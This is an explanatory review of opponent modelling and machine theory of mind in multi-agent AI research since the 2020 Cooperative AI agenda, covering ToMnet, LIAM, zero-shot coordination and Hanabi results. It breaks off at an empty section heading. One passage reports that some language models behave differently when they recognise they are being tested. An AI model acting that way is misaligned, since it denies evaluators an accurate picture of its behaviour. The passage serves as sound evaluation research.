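# Opponent Modelling and Machine Theory of Mind since 2020, Measured against the Cooperative AI Agenda

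## What did the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda ask machines to understand?

Opponent modelling means building a model of another agent's strategy, goals or beliefs from its behaviour. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a program, a robot or a person. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict what others will do. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked on opponent modelling since the 1950s, and on programs that reason about other agents' beliefs since at least the 1980s. In December 2020, eight researchers made both part of a wider programme they called Cooperative AI, and put understanding first among the capabilities that cooperation needs.

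Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess, and note that many researchers still use it for models of any other agent. The neutral word "partner" covers every other agent in an interaction, whether or not its interests agree with one's own. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its current goal or its class of behaviour (for example, "aggressive").

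One of the oldest examples, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player counts the other's past moves and treats the frequencies as probabilities. If a partner has gone left in seven rounds out of ten, the model gives left a probability of 0.7 in the next round, and the player can plan around that prediction. An agent that predicts a class of behaviour can instead pick a ready-made strategy that works well against that class. Counting past moves becomes unreliable when the partner changes its behaviour, as partners that are also learning do. Early methods mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the partner's behaviour was fixed.

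Psychologists test for theory of mind with a short story. In the version that Leslie (2000) tells, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. To work out that she will look in the basket, the child must understand that Sally wants the marble and believes it is still where she left it. The test requires Sally's belief to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble without considering Sally's mind. Children pass by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994), who credits the term "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff in 1978. Tests that ask how someone with a mistaken belief will behave are called false-belief tests. The child taking such a test is a spectator who doesn't affect what Sally does and whose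 own goals don't depend on predicting it correctly.

### The agenda and its definition

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, covers AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It divides the capabilities this takes into four: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. In one of its examples, a self-driving car can deal well with others on the road only if it knows the local conventions, recognises that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes, and can judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian with a phone has noticed it.

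Section 4.1 of the paper covers understanding. An agent understands, in this sense, when it "adequately takes into account" the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. This is broader than the everyday meaning because the agent's predictions may be implicit. A program that searches ahead through a model of its partner makes explicit predictions. A strategy that evolution or trial-and-error learning has fitted to the behaviour of others also counts as understanding, even though it contains no identifiable predictions.

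Their example is tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Dafoe and colleagues spell out the predictions implicit in this rule: cooperating first may lead the partner to cooperate, retaliation deters further defection, and forgiveness lets the pair recover after a mistake. A game theorist might choose the rule for these reasons, but a population of very simple programs might also arrive at it without any reasoning.

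This definition is broad. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, and the paper notes that every such strategy implicitly contains a correct prediction of what the others do. By this definition, two programs that have trained together until neither can improve therefore seem to understand each other. Whether either understands anyone else depends on the meaning of "adequately", which the paper does not specify.

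### What understanding is worth: a worked game

The paper's simplest case is a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column wants to work on C, preferably with Row. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
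| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Row thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*. Row then expects *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), or 1.1*p* − 0.1, from choosing C and 1 − *p* from choosing D. C is the better choice only when *p* is above 11/21, or about 0.52. If Row has no idea what Column will do and sets *p* at 0.5, it expects 0.45 from C and 0.50 from D, so it chooses D. If Column chooses C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. Row's regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best response to Column's choice, is 1.

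Row can resolve the difficulty by looking at Column's payoffs. If Row chooses C, Column gets 1 from C and 0 from D. If Row chooses D, Column gets 0.5 from C and 0 from D. Column prefers C either way, so if Row knows this and trusts Column to follow its own interest, Row can set *p* close to 1 and choose C. Row doesn't need to know what Column expects Row to do, because Column's choice doesn't depend on it.

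Row could become confident enough that Column will choose C either by knowing Column's preferences or by observing past play. If Row used fictitious play, it would choose C as soon as Column had done so in more than 52 per cent of the rounds observed. At a first meeting Row has no record to use, so it has to reason from what Column wants.

### The four subproblems

Dafoe and colleagues divide understanding into the world, behaviour, preferences and recursive beliefs. Understanding the world means predicting the consequences of one's own actions, as far as they affect one's payoff. This is already the central problem for an agent learning alone, and other agents complicate it because they have knowledge of their own. An investor and an entrepreneur may each hold half the evidence on whether a business would succeed, and neither half may be enough to justify investing. They can just talk if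 they share an interest, but if their interests diverge, the investor cannot take the entrepreneur's word and has to look for costly signals, which are actions too difficult to fake. The textbook example is a good grade in an arduous course.

Behaviour is the subproblem closest to opponent modelling. To keep cooperation going, each side needs some understanding of how the other would respond to cooperation and to defection. Dafoe and colleagues think cooperation is harder to start than to sustain, because the agents have no experience of the better arrangement to learn from and must imagine it or find it by chance. The rest of their scheme depends on the claim that an agent that understood its partner's strategy well enough would need nothing more to find and sustain whatever cooperation is feasible. They include preferences and beliefs because that level of understanding is generally out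 of reach. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation, there are far too many possible strategies to search, nobody can observe one directly, and partners may have reasons to misrepresent theirs. It is often easier to work out what a partner wants and believes, and to predict its behaviour from that.

Preferences are also hard to learn. People may be unable to state them fully or may not be conscious of them, and they may misstate them on purpose when interests conflict. The agenda draws on existing research on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Much of that research concerns one machine that should serve one person, which Dafoe and colleagues call a vertical coordination problem. They focus instead on horizontal problems, which involve two or more parties whose preferences should all count.

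A recursive belief is a belief about another agent's beliefs, which may themselves be about one's own. The assurance game doesn't require such beliefs, but the paper's second game, the Stag Hunt, does. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and anyone who settles for hare gets 0. Hunting stag is better on average than settling for hare only if the other hunter will join with a probability above 6/11, about 0.55. Because both hunters face the same choice, what each does depends on what they expect the other to do, which in turn depends on what the other expects of them. Knowing the payoffs perfectly doesn't resolve this uncertainty. The paper uses the game to motivate communication, since a believable announcement of "stag" would resolve it. Common knowledge would too, meaning that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and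 so on for enough levels. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of such reasoning, though they also warn that more of it can sometimes undermine cooperation.

### Away from zero-sum games

The best-known machine victories before 2020 came in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a field that would "point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas", where individual incentives conflict with the common good. They gave two reasons for thinking zero-sum games had received too much attention. First, if each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Second, they classified multi-agent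 papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, work on conflicting interests drew around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that papers made to multi-agent research, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent work. They acknowledge that a keyword count is a rough measure, but the gap is wide.

This preference changes why an agent needs to understand others. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can plan for the worst possible opponent and be guaranteed at least that result against any other. Modelling the particular opponent is optional, though it helps the agent exploit the mistakes that real players make, as Albrecht and Stone explain. Worst-case planning does badly in the assurance game. Choosing D guarantees Row at least 0, while C risks −0.1, so a cautious Row picks D and misses the joint project. Even the best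 random mixture of the two choices guarantees only about 0.48, less than half of what Row gets by knowing what Column wants.

The agenda focuses mostly on mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A partner in such a game may have something to hide, and an agent can use the same insight into its partner to help or exploit them.

### Criteria for a field without targets

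The paper's introduction calls for training tasks in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", but gives no benchmark, score or date. The conclusion lists agreeing on goals among the field's remaining tasks, and that work was still unfinished years later. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of the agenda, describes cooperative intelligence as a set of skills that further research must define. In 2025, the foundation was still inviting grant proposals for definitions, metrics and evaluation methods under a high-priority area called *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*.

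Anyone assessing the work since 2020 therefore has to choose the criteria. The four used here come from a reading of the agenda, but Dafoe and colleagues did not present them as tests.

- Does the system handle partners it was not trained with?
- Does it use its model of them when it acts?
- Does the joint outcome improve?
- Does all this hold with humans, and with mixed motives?

Unfamiliar partners matter because of the gap in the definition. A Row that has learned to choose C every time gets the best possible result with the Column of the assurance game, and an observer might credit it with understanding. With a Column that always chooses D, it earns −0.1, while a Row that understood its partner would earn 1. An observer can tell the two Rows apart only by changing the partner. The paper supports the demand for unfamiliar partners in general terms. It contrasts narrow cooperative intelligence,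 which is brittle to changes, with the general kind that it attributes to humans, and it calls for algorithms that can carry social norms over to new co-players.

The phrase "takes into account" in the agenda's definition means that an agent must use its model of others when it acts. A system may answer every question about Sally correctly and still act as if Sally knew where the marble was. Literal theory of mind is correctly stating or predicting another agent's beliefs or actions when asked. Functional theory of mind is choosing actions that suit the particular partner, and this is the kind the agenda's definition calls for. Some recent experiments record both. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which applies the term "opponent modelling" to language models, the models play a game between a seeker and a hider. In one version, a model must estimate the opponent's strategy, predict the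 opponent's next action and state the best reply before it moves. A researcher can then tell whether a loss began with a bad prediction or whether the model predicted well and ignored its own prediction.

The agenda's stated purpose is to improve joint welfare, so an agent that predicts others perfectly but leaves everyone no better off does not serve it. But good joint outcomes are weak evidence by themselves. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that language models may cooperate in toy games because they are poor at pursuing goals, or because their training data included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some also behave differently when they recognise a test. She proposes evaluating separately each property that produces cooperation, including theory of mind. For theory of mind, she asks whether an agent can model others' preferences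 and decision processes, predict their responses, and understand how they model it. These questions closely follow section 4.1 of the agenda.

The paper itself stresses humans and mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. They expected much research to stay with pure common interest, and said that work on mixed motives would have to complement it. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since taken a firmer line. Its *Research Grants 2025* told applicants that the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that the foundation was much less likely to rate work on fully cooperative settings highly.

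### Existence and credit

Even if a capability described in the agenda now exists, the agenda may not have brought it about, because much of the relevant work is older. Albrecht and Stone had surveyed a mature field three years earlier, and Dafoe and colleagues cite their survey, along with existing research on coordination games and on learning other agents' preferences. Dafoe and colleagues wrote the agenda for NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* workshop, whose call for papers listed "Theory of mind and peer modelling" as one of ten topics, so the organisers expected people to be working on it already.

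The agenda's influence is easier to trace through funding. In May 2021, several of its authors co-wrote a commentary in *Nature* announcing the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit. Dafoe and Thore Graepel, another co-author of the agenda, are trustees of the foundation, and three more co-authors are advisers. The foundation's list of grants in December 2024 included $123,682 for a definition of intention that agents could use to cooperate, £10,000 for work on steering what other agents learn, and $134,175 for a contest on adapting to novel partners in mixed-motive games, which drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Even a grant does not prove that the work depended on the agenda, and the foundation's own guidelines include the question of whether a project would be likely to happen anyway.

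Language models make it harder to judge how much credit the agenda deserves for later progress. The *Nature* commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, as the way to get machines to cooperate with one another. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, shared its goals but was less sure of the method. Shah suggested that it might work better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative. If a model does learn to understand others from general training on text, the agenda will have described that capability without having caused it.

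## Can a learned model predict what an unfamiliar agent will do?

Fictitious play predicts an agent's moves by counting its past ones, so it has no data at a first meeting. A model trained on many other agents can start with a prediction based on how they behaved and adjust it as it observes the new one. Researchers had such models before the Cooperative AI agenda appeared, and have since connected them to programs that act on the predictions. How well the models predict a new agent depends on whether agents of its type were in the training data. Most experiments test new agents of known types, and the few that test unseen types give weaker results.

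### ToMnet, an observer that does not act

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that observes an agent moving around a small grid and predicts what it will do next. The network has three parts. A character network turns records of the agent's past episodes into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the agent's usual behaviour. A mental-state network does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the grid and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will end up collecting and the squares it will visit. Training on many agents teaches the network to predict a new agent's behaviour from little evidence, an approach called meta-learning.

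The simplest ToMnet experiment shows why the training population matters. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In some populations almost every agent had a strong favourite, while in others agents mixed their actions more evenly. For agents drawn this way, the best estimate of the probability that an agent will take a given action is (*k* + α)/(*n* + 5α), where *k* is the number of times it took that action in *n* observations and α is small when agents have strong favourites. If a new agent moves left once, the estimate that it will move left again rises from 0.20 to 0.96 when α is 0.01, but only to 0.25 when α is 3. ToMnet came close to the best estimate for the population it had trained on, but it predicted less well for agents from another population, where one observation should have changed the estimate by a different amount. A ToMnet trained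 on two very different populations learned to handle both.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that had learned by trial and error. Some were blind, some could see a five-by-five window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. It inferred each agent's type from its past behaviour, and it also separated the memoryless agents that followed walls clockwise from those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. The test agents came from new training runs, but they belonged to the same types as the agents in ToMnet's training data.

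The false-belief experiment used similar agents. An agent would see its preferred object, walk away to a subgoal, and then go back for the object. When it reached the subgoal, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent changed course if the swap happened within its view, and otherwise headed back to the old location, as Sally does in the Sally-Anne test. ToMnet, which received the state of the whole grid, predicted both patterns, even when its training data had contained no swaps.

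ToMnet may have produced this result without representing beliefs, by learning that distant changes don't affect behaviour. It must have learned more than a single rule about distance, though, because when agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from each agent's past behaviour roughly how far that agent could see and adjusted its predictions to match. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that this kind of prediction can arise just from observing competent agents with limited sight, and gave the architecture no special credit. ToMnet also learned to report agents' beliefs explicitly, but only by training on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were, which real partners seldom supply.

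Like the child in the Sally test, ToMnet only observed. Each agent was alone on its grid, ToMnet had an unrestricted view, and nothing depended on whether its predictions were right. Rabinowitz and colleagues said an important next step was to put ToMnet inside an agent that has to act.

### Feeding the model into a policy

A policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. Many methods for giving a policy information about a partner required access, during play, to what the partner saw and did. In June 2020, six months before the agenda, *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM, which needs that access only during training.

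1. An encoder network reads the agent's own observations and past actions, one step at a time, and produces an embedding.
2. A decoder network tries to reconstruct from the embedding what the partner is observing and doing at that moment. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the embedding comes to carry information about the partner.
3. The policy receives the embedding together with the agent's own observation, and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.
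4. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. The agent plays with only the encoder and the policy.

In one test game, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to send each other messages. In one episode, the agent using LIAM was red. At the start, the decoder scored all three possible colours about equally. By the seventh step it scored blue highest, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages and observing how its partner moved in response, and after the tenth step it turned towards the red landmark. Across episodes, LIAM identified the agent's own colour and the partner's action with over 90 per cent accuracy after ten steps.

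Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in this cooperative game, in a mixed-motive foraging game and in a competitive predator-prey game. In all three, its rewards were closer to those of an agent with full access to its partner's observations and actions than to those of an agent with no explicit model. In the colour game, a version that predicted only the agent's own next observation and action did worst of all the variants. So modelling the partner improved the agent's choices, an effect that the ToMnet experiments could not test.

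However, the agent had already trained with these partners, because each game used the same ten fixed partner policies in training and in the test. The agent wasn't told which sort of partner it was facing and had to work this out within a single episode. Papoudakis and colleagues later recombined the parts of the colour-game policies into 100 partners. LIAM performed better with these than a rival method that tried to identify which policy it faced, but it had again trained with all 100.

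LIAM assumes that a partner's current observation and action are the right things to predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right things to predict depend on the game. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, while a chess player also needs to think about positions several moves ahead. Their system, MIX, has four encoders that learn to predict, respectively, the opponent's action, the opponent's observation, a future state of the game, and the agent's own rewards over the next few steps. Another network learns how much weight to give each encoder's embedding, and the policy receives the weighted combination.

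An agent can model its opponents by learning to predict its own rewards. When its success depends on what others do, an embedding that predicts its rewards must contain whatever matters about the others and can leave out the rest. In training, the encoder has to pick out the total reward that followed a given moment from a batch of totals that followed other moments. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also checked whether the embedding contained information about the opponent. From the embedding alone, a simple classifier could identify which opponent the agent was facing far better than chance, and better than it could from an untrained network. This is still a narrow understanding of the opponent, because it leaves out anything that matters to the opponent but doesn't affect the agent.

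The results support the claim that no single target is best everywhere. Among policies that used just one embedding, the reward embedding did best in predator-prey and foraging, but it did poorly in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker where the opponent's hidden card matters most. LIAM was among the best methods in Kuhn poker but did poorly in the other two games. MIX matched or beat the other methods in nearly every setting.

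MIX was also tested against opponents absent from its training, and every method did worse against them. These new opponents were still similar to the training ones. In Kuhn poker, two numbers describe any sensible strategy for the second player, and these strategies fall into six regions, each with its own winning reply. The researchers drew one new opponent from each region. In predator-prey and foraging, the same learning algorithm produced both the training and test opponents. In the most complex game, a football simulation with five defenders and a goalkeeper, the researchers tested MIX only against the built-in opponents it had trained with.

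### When does the prediction pay?

Papers on opponent modelling usually report that the model beats a baseline, without saying when or why. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) looked for the conditions under which it does. (The paper came out in October 2026, ahead of a conference in May 2027.) In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each can see only two or five squares away, and not through walls. Each piece of food is worth one point, split if the agents arrive together. One map has seven pieces spread out behind walls, and the other has five close together in the middle. Both maps are symmetric, so the value of the game to each player is half the food, or 3.5 points on the sparse map and 2.5 on the dense one.

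The opponent model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads up to 50 past observations, along with the changes between them, which show when the opponent has just gone out of view. It outputs a heatmap of the probability that each square is the opponent's next goal. Once a training episode ends, the food the opponent reached becomes the label for the steps leading up to it. The policy network receives the heatmap as an extra layer on top of the map of walls, food and positions. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the model on recorded games first. Without that, the early heatmaps were noise, and the policy network learned to ignore them and never learned to use later ones.

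This agent and a baseline without the heatmap were trained against a "greedy" opponent that heads for the nearest food it believes is available and gives up on it when the agent seems closer. On the sparse map, where training succeeded, the agent with the heatmap recovered 95 per cent of the game's value when it could see two squares and 99.9 per cent when it could see five. The baseline recovered 77 to 88 per cent. On the dense map, under the same training method, both agents scored between 96 and 101 per cent, since losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby.

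Both agents trained successfully when each update took account of the next three moves. When each update took account of only the next move, the baseline often failed, but the agent with the opponent model never collapsed. On the sparse map with the wider view, all three of the baseline's training runs ended at 37 to 46 per cent of the game's value.

Petran and Edelkamp tested whether the agent used its predictions during play by setting the heatmap to zero after training. The table gives the agent's lead over the baseline, in points, on the sparse map with three-move updates. The "simple" opponent picks a piece of food at random and heads for it. The "tracker" sees everything and races the agent to the food nearest to it.

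| Opponent | Squares visible | Lead with heatmap | Lead when blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Blindfolding the agent removed its lead over the baseline in all but one row. But with one-move updates, the blindfolded agent kept a lead of 0.28 to 0.92 points. In those conditions, much of the model's contribution was to make training work at all.

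There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The policy network was never trained on a blank heatmap, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge. Each condition had only three training runs. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the baseline never receives, so some of the original advantage came from comparing an agent with a memory to one without. When both agents had a running map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the lead over the baseline, averaged over both training methods, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 points with the wider view and from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrower one.

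Against the tracker, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Petran and Edelkamp argue that this is because a forager's goal is a fact about the environment that the agent can't see for itself, whereas the tracker's goal is the agent, which already knows where it is going. That is plausible, but the cause may instead be that the opponent model hadn't been trained on that type of opponent. The simple opponent was new to the policy, but its games were in the opponent model's training data. Only the tracker was new to both, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

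### Estimating a strategy of an unknown type

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) tests new types of opponent more directly. Its methods estimate an opponent's whole strategy from repeated play in which some information stays hidden, such as the cards of a player who folds. The learner then computes its best response to that estimate.

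The first method, SLME, starts with a library of known strategies and finds the mixture that best fits the record. Suppose the library holds a tough negotiator who rejects a certain offer 80 per cent of the time and a soft one who rejects it 20 per cent of the time, and the opponent has rejected it in 60 rounds out of 100. SLME would estimate that the opponent plays tough two-thirds of the time, because ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6. An older approach, which assumes that the opponent is always one or the other, would wrongly favour "tough" by odds of about a trillion to one. The other method, OISR, uses no library and estimates the opponent's choices directly from the situations that could have produced the record.

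Nguyen and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the learner's regret if it assumes that the opponent picks every legal action equally often. They used Leduc, a simplified poker game, and Deal or No Deal, in which two players with private valuations divide a set of items and get nothing if they fail to agree. When the library covered the opponent's style, SLME's regret was below 0.01 after one observed game for each decision situation the opponent could face, which in Leduc means 468 hands. When no mixture of library strategies matched the opponent, SLME did no better than assuming equally likely actions. OISR reduced regret to 0.02–0.06 in that case, but needed a hundred times as many games, or 46,800 hands of Leduc. In live play over 4,680 hands, its regret against such opponents averaged 0.49.

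The unmatched opponents were an extreme case because Nguyen and colleagues generated these opponents' choices at random for every situation, so nothing learned in one situation helped in another. A real stranger would probably be more predictable. But OISR's regret is guaranteed to fall to zero eventually only if the opponent never changes its strategy and the learner explores enough. Adding a little random play to meet the exploration condition raised its average regret in Leduc from 0.49 to 1.4.

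### Competitive games and cooperative uses

The agenda asked for research on games in which both sides can gain. Work on learned opponent models has only partly moved that way.

| | Opposed interests | Mixed motives | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Predator-prey | Foraging | Colour game |
| Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues | Kuhn poker, predator-prey, football | Foraging | None |
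| Petran and Edelkamp | Foraging with limited vision | None | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Leduc poker | Deal or No Deal | None |

Six of these ten tests are purely competitive. Every partner is a program with a fixed strategy, and outside the colour game the scores measure only how well the learner does for itself. Dafoe and colleagues noticed a shift towards common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, but that research is mostly about coordinating with new partners. Much of it doesn't use explicit opponent models.

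Predicting what someone will do arguably takes the same evidence whether one means to help them or beat them, and a good deal of work supports this. LIAM used the same design in all three kinds of game. Nguyen and colleagues' methods don require the opponent's payoffs, and they work in both poker and negotiation. *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses ToMnet's three networks to model teammates. Dafoe and colleagues granted that research on conflict can carry over to cooperation. Their example was counterfactual regret minimisation, which improves a strategy by tracking how much better other choices would have done. It came out of poker research and later helped in mixed-motive games.

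The reply is convincing about inference, but less convincing about how the learner uses what it infers. In Deal or No Deal, the best response to a fixed negotiator is whatever earns the learner most, even if another deal would give the two a higher total. A partner with a fixed strategy also can't learn a more cooperative one, so these experiments can't show how two agents might start cooperating, which Dafoe and colleagues thought was often harder than sustaining cooperation. Separate research on learning-aware agents addresses that question. The tracker result may matter here too, because a helpful teammate's next action, like the tracker's, depends on what it expects the learner to do. If Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is right, extrapolating such a partner's path would add little.

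There is little reason to credit the agenda for this line of work. ToMnet and LIAM predate the agenda, and the three papers from 2026 all cite Albrecht and Stone's survey of opponent modelling but not the agenda.

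## Can agents work well with partners they have never met?

An opponent model is of little use until it has some record of a partner's behaviour. Much of the research on cooperating with strangers does not use such a model, and instead tries to train agents whose habits a stranger can work with from the first move. This is called zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together. An older term, ad hoc teamwork, covers joining teammates of any kind, including ones built by quite different methods. Papers on zero-shot coordination often make the easier assumption that the partner's designer used the same training method and was also preparing for strangers. In nearly all of this work the partners share every reward, so they fail because they misunderstand each other, not because their interests conflict.

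### Why self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Both sides change together, so training reinforces any signal that happens to work, however arbitrary. This does little harm in two-player zero-sum games, where self-play tends towards a strategy that is safe against any opponent. But a cooperative game can have many equally good solutions, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and a training run finds one of them by chance. Agents that have learned different solutions can then fail to coordinate when they are paired.

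*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Two players who cannot communicate each pull a lever, and they earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and gets a perfect score with a copy of itself. But two agents trained separately each settle on an arbitrary one of the nine, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that a player can single out from the rules alone, and two players who both notice this earn 0.9 every time.

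The paper's remedy, Other-Play, builds this reasoning into training. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the game randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable, so one player's "lever 3" may be the other's "lever 7". Suppose the agent pulls one of the 1-point levers with probability *p* and the 0.9 lever otherwise. Its expected payoff is *p*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *p*)², because two relabelled copies that both pull a 1-point lever match only one time in nine. The payoff is highest, at 0.9, when the agent always pulls the 0.9 lever (*p* = 0), and is only 0.11 when it always pulls a 1-point lever (*p* = 1).

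The 0.9 lever is a safe choice only with a partner that reasons the same way. An agent trained by ordinary self-play never pulls it, so an Other-Play agent paired with one gets no reward, and its regret is 1. Other-Play also needs its designers to list the game's symmetries, and even a correct list may not be enough for coordination. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-stage lever game to show that Other-Play can leave incompatible policies tied for best, in which case separate training runs still need a common way to break the tie.

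### What a hint means in Hanabi

The standard test in this field is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The players build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, and score a point per card, for a maximum of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and under the standard rules the team then scores zero. Players have to work out their own cards from the hints others choose to give.

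Good teams read more into a hint than it literally says. If partners mention a card's colour only when that card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Agents that train together can make a hint mean almost anything. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second". Agents trained by the leading self-play method of the time averaged 23.97 points with themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents.

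Relabelling the five colours during training raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Teaching the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points earned before a team lost all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

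Relabelling colours can't prevent every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tried to remove the hidden assumptions altogether. Their agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, but plans as if both players will act sensibly from now on. A randomly chosen hint reveals nothing about the partner's intentions, so the agent learns from "green" only that the card is green.

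A small game shows why an agent needs different assumptions about its partner's past and future actions. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but about half of them use it to signal a cat and the others a dog, so in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired, they gain 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest. An agent that assumes its partner acts at random in the future as well as the past ends the game at once, because it assumes Bob would guess at random even after seeing the pet. The Off-Belief Learning agent removes the wall, and every pairing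 earns 5.

Hanabi is too large for an exact calculation, so the agent learns to estimate which hands it might hold if its partner had been playing at random. It samples one of these hands, simulates the next couple of moves, and learns from the result. This produces a "level 1" policy. Hu and colleagues then repeat the procedure with the level 1 policy in place of the random player. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner tends to share useful facts, so it can draw conclusions from what the partner chooses to say. Each further level adds another step of reasoning. In theory each level has only one solution, which every training run should find.

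| Method | With itself | In cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used different networks, so their row is only roughly comparable. At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 points with no conventions. By level 4, the agents do almost as well with each other as any self-play team, and they score only a third of a point less with a separately trained partner.

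More levels don't help with every partner. With an agent that communicated through number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. The extra reasoning starts from an assumption about how partners play that events in the game can't change. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and form new conventions partway through a game, which their method can't do.

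### Many partners or many kitchens

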